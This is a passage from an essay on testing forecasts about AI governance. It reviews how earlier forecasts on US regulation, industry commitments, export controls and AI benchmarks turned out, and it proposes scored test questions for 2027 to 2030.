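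Few governance questions are independent, because a single president or scare can determine the outcome of many of them. Smaller differences in skill take longer to detect. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) suggest that reliable scores may require more than 100 questions that resolve soon.

Forecasts with long deadlines take even longer to test. If the optimist's 40% covers twelve years and the chance is the same every year, it comes to about 4% a year, while the pessimist's 5% comes to about 0.4%. A year without a deal then favours the pessimist by only 1.04 to 1. People who cite each failed summit as proof that the pessimists were right give it far too much weight.

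### How earlier forecasts turned out

In the spring of 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop for about 20 professional forecasters and AI specialists. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports their median forecasts, which are typically based on only five or six people's answers.

| Event | Deadline | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
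|---|---|---|---|
| The US requires developers to report large training runs | By 2026 | 15% | Required from October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |
| The US restricts computing power for AI | By 2027 | 15% | No limit on training |
| Three of the largest developers jointly commit to constrain development or deployment | Before 2027 | 50% | Several near misses |
| Open-source developers match GPT-4 | By 2027 | 45% | Yes |
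| The US and China sign a treaty on transparency about large training runs | By 2030 | 16% | No treaty yet |

The workshop participants concluded that "meaningful" US policy action was unlikely before 2027. They defined "meaningful" as reducing existential risk by more than a trivial amount, and no official source will ever confirm that a policy has done so. Their narrower forecasts are easier to check. They were right to doubt that the United States would limit training, but may have been wrong about reporting.

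Biden signed the order on reporting about five months after Aldred published the results. According to Longterm Wiki, no model had reached the order's main threshold when Trump revoked it. If a requirement counts as soon as it exists, the 15% forecast scores 0.72, which is very bad. If the requirement still had to be in force in 2026, the same forecast scores 0.02, which is excellent.

The 50% forecast of a joint commitment is also hard to score. *Pacing the Frontier* came from employees, not companies, and the executives who endorsed Amodei's proposals did not sign a common text. The companies did sign the White House accord in September, so the score may depend on whether a promise to police themselves counts as a commitment to constrain development.

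Forecasters were confident and right on a similar question with a deadline one year earlier. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) stood at 0.5% shortly before the end of 2025, and Metaculus' related question *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?* resolved no. Forecasters also gave a 0.1% chance that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a pause in large training runs before 2026. OpenAI halted training about seven months after that deadline, so a forecaster could have scored almost perfectly without foreseeing the halt.

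RAND's forecasters were equally successful on federal law. They gave a 1% chance that the United States would enact substantive AI regulation before 2026, and it did not. Their forecast was already 1% in June 2025, before the answer was obvious. The question's criteria made this outcome more likely, because they excluded executive orders and research funding. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, also did not count, because RAND judged that it regulates content, not AI systems.

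Forecasters changed their minds much more about export controls. In July 2025, forecasters in the RAND Forecasting Initiative put the chance of new controls on AI chips, cloud access or model weights that year at 56%. By early December, they had cut it to 10%. Scoring only the last forecast would hide most of that uncertainty, so it is better to score forecasts made at fixed times, such as 12 months and 6 months before the deadline.

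The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a larger test. It had 169 participants, both experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions have now resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely they thought four results that AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
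| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it by more. But both groups expected too much progress on climate technology. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

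Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a typical individual in either group did no better than predicting no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending existing trends. A governance forecaster should therefore compare any forecast with the prediction that nothing new will happen by the deadline. That prediction would have done well on US federal law in 2025, but it would have been wrong about the first restriction on access to a model and the first training halt by a leading developer.

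### What errors about AI progress mean for policy

People who underestimated AI progress may also have underestimated how soon governments would act. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will be alarmingly capable by 2028. They think a government will restrict a model by then with 60% probability if it is, and 10% if it is not. Their overall forecast is 20%:

(0.2 × 60%) + (0.8 × 10%) = 20%

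If forecasters should have given alarming capabilities a 60% chance, correcting that estimate raises their forecast of a restriction to 40% without changing their view of governments.

Events in 2026 partly support this. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes the 2 June executive order as a response to the security weaknesses that models like Mythos had revealed. Ten days later, the government imposed mandatory restrictions on two models. But Trump had cancelled a stricter version of the order because he feared it would make the United States less competitive, and the version he signed did not require companies to share information about their models. An alarming advance can therefore make leaders more worried about both the danger and losing the race.

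Faster progress also brings forward the date by which rules have to work. If a forecaster expected a law in 2032 and dangerous AI in 2035, and new evidence moves these dates to 2029 and 2028, the forecaster should expect the law sooner but be less confident that it will pass in time. So past errors about capabilities are a reason to raise the odds that governments will act, but not necessarily the odds that they will succeed.

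Forecasters should also avoid correcting the same error twice. The Forecasting Research Institute found that LEAP's experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026, so someone who assumes that the panel still underestimates AI as much as the 2022 forecasters did might overcorrect. The errors on climate technology are another reason for caution, since a treaty, like a carbon-removal plant, needs money, equipment and many people's agreement.

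### What testing cannot settle

Forecasts can change the outcomes they predict. If a diplomat reads that a treaty has a 5% chance of success and gives up, the forecast has made failure more likely. A forecast that an accident is likely may persuade companies to prevent it. The 2023 workshop was meant to help American policymakers reduce AI risk, so its organizers presumably hoped that some of its gloomier forecasts would turn out wrong.

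A good record on short-term questions also may not show whose long-term view to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Resolving even the best near-term cruxes in the adversarial collaboration would barely narrow the gap between the camps. This is less of a problem for governance forecasts with deadlines in 2030, but success also includes rules that last and reduce harm, and finding out whether they do may take decades.

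Successful governance may leave little visible evidence. Suppose good rules cut the chance of a serious accident over five years from 20% to 10%. Five years without an accident would then have a 90% chance with the rules and an 80% chance without them, a ratio of about 1.1 to 1, so it would be only weak evidence that the rules worked. Records of evaluators stopping dangerous models would be better evidence, provided that companies had to disclose those records.

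Researchers sometimes avoid a long wait, or a question with no objective answer, by asking forecasters what other experts will say. The answers can be mistaken for the probability of the outcome itself. The 2025 report on the LEAP panel by Murphy and colleagues originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI progress would be "rapid" by 2030, but the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for reality. The researchers corrected the wording after readers pointed out the difference.

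The two numbers can differ a lot. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose that scenario, and if it does not, she expects 15% to choose it anyway. Her average prediction for the panel is then:

(0.1 × 90%) + (0.9 × 15%) = 22.5%

Her answer would look like more than double her real estimate. Some panellists may also have misread the question and given their own probability, so we cannot tell from the corrected wording what each of them meant. The researchers had good reason to ask about the panel, because they can check its votes in 2030, whereas nobody can objectively measure whether progress was "rapid". Questions about whether governance is "effective" have the same problem. The safest approach is to ask people for both their own view and their prediction of the panel's, and to report the two separately.

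### Test questions for 2027 to 2030

The questions in the final table cover the five links in the chain and the overall outcome. The probabilities are examples of what someone fairly optimistic or fairly pessimistic about governance might reasonably expect. Forecasters should write down their own probabilities before the events occur.

Several questions build on existing ones. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the United States would require safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029 (*If Trump is elected president in 2024*, 2025). Manifold has a question on whether the United States and China will commit to a shared technical safety benchmark by the end of 2027.

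The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is one possible source for testing forecasts about company restraint. In July 2026 the institute gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and found that leading companies had weakened important commitments (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The index appears regularly and covers many companies, but the institute has campaigned for a pause and can change how it awards grades. The table therefore uses both the index and a question about what one company does when an evaluator objects, since the answer to that question depends less on the institute's judgement.

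The accident question is conditional, so if no serious accident happens by the end of 2029, forecasters should annul it rather than count it as a no. A serious accident, by the LEAP panel's definition, is one that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage.

If the other seven questions all resolved no, multiplying the ratios would favour the pessimist by about 34 to 1. That overstates the evidence, because the questions overlap. In the earlier example, if there is no verification pilot, the optimist's forecast of a binding limit falls from 40% to 15% and the pessimist's from 5% to 2%. A later failure to agree on a limit would then favour the pessimist by only about 1.15 to 1, instead of 1.6 to 1.

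| Crux | Question | Source | Optimist | Pessimist | A yes favours the optimist by | A no favours the pessimist by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company restraint | By the end of 2027, will a frontier developer stop training or withhold a model for at least 90 days because an outside evaluator objects? | Statements by the company and the evaluator | 35% | 5% | 7 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Company restraint | By the end of 2028, will at least two frontier developers get a B or better in the same AI Safety Index? | Future of Life Institute | 50% | 15% | 3.3 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
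| Law | Before 20 January 2029, will a US federal law, regulation or executive order require safety checks for frontier models? | Official text | 55% | 15% | 3.7 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| Law | By the end of 2028, will California, New York or Illinois penalize a frontier developer under its frontier AI law? | Court or state records | 50% | 15% | 3.3 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Rival states | By the end of 2027, will the US and China commit to a shared technical benchmark for AI safety? | Joint statement | 40% | 10% | 4 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
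| Verification | By the end of 2027, will the two governments agree to let inspectors count chips in one data centre in each country? | Statements by both governments | 50% | 10% | 5 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Accidents | If a serious AI accident happens by the end of 2029, will the US impose a new binding safety rule on frontier developers within 12 months? | Official text | 70% | 25% | 2.8 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
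| Overall outcome | By the end of 2030, will the US and China agree to a binding limit on AI development? | Published agreement | 40% | 5% | 8 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
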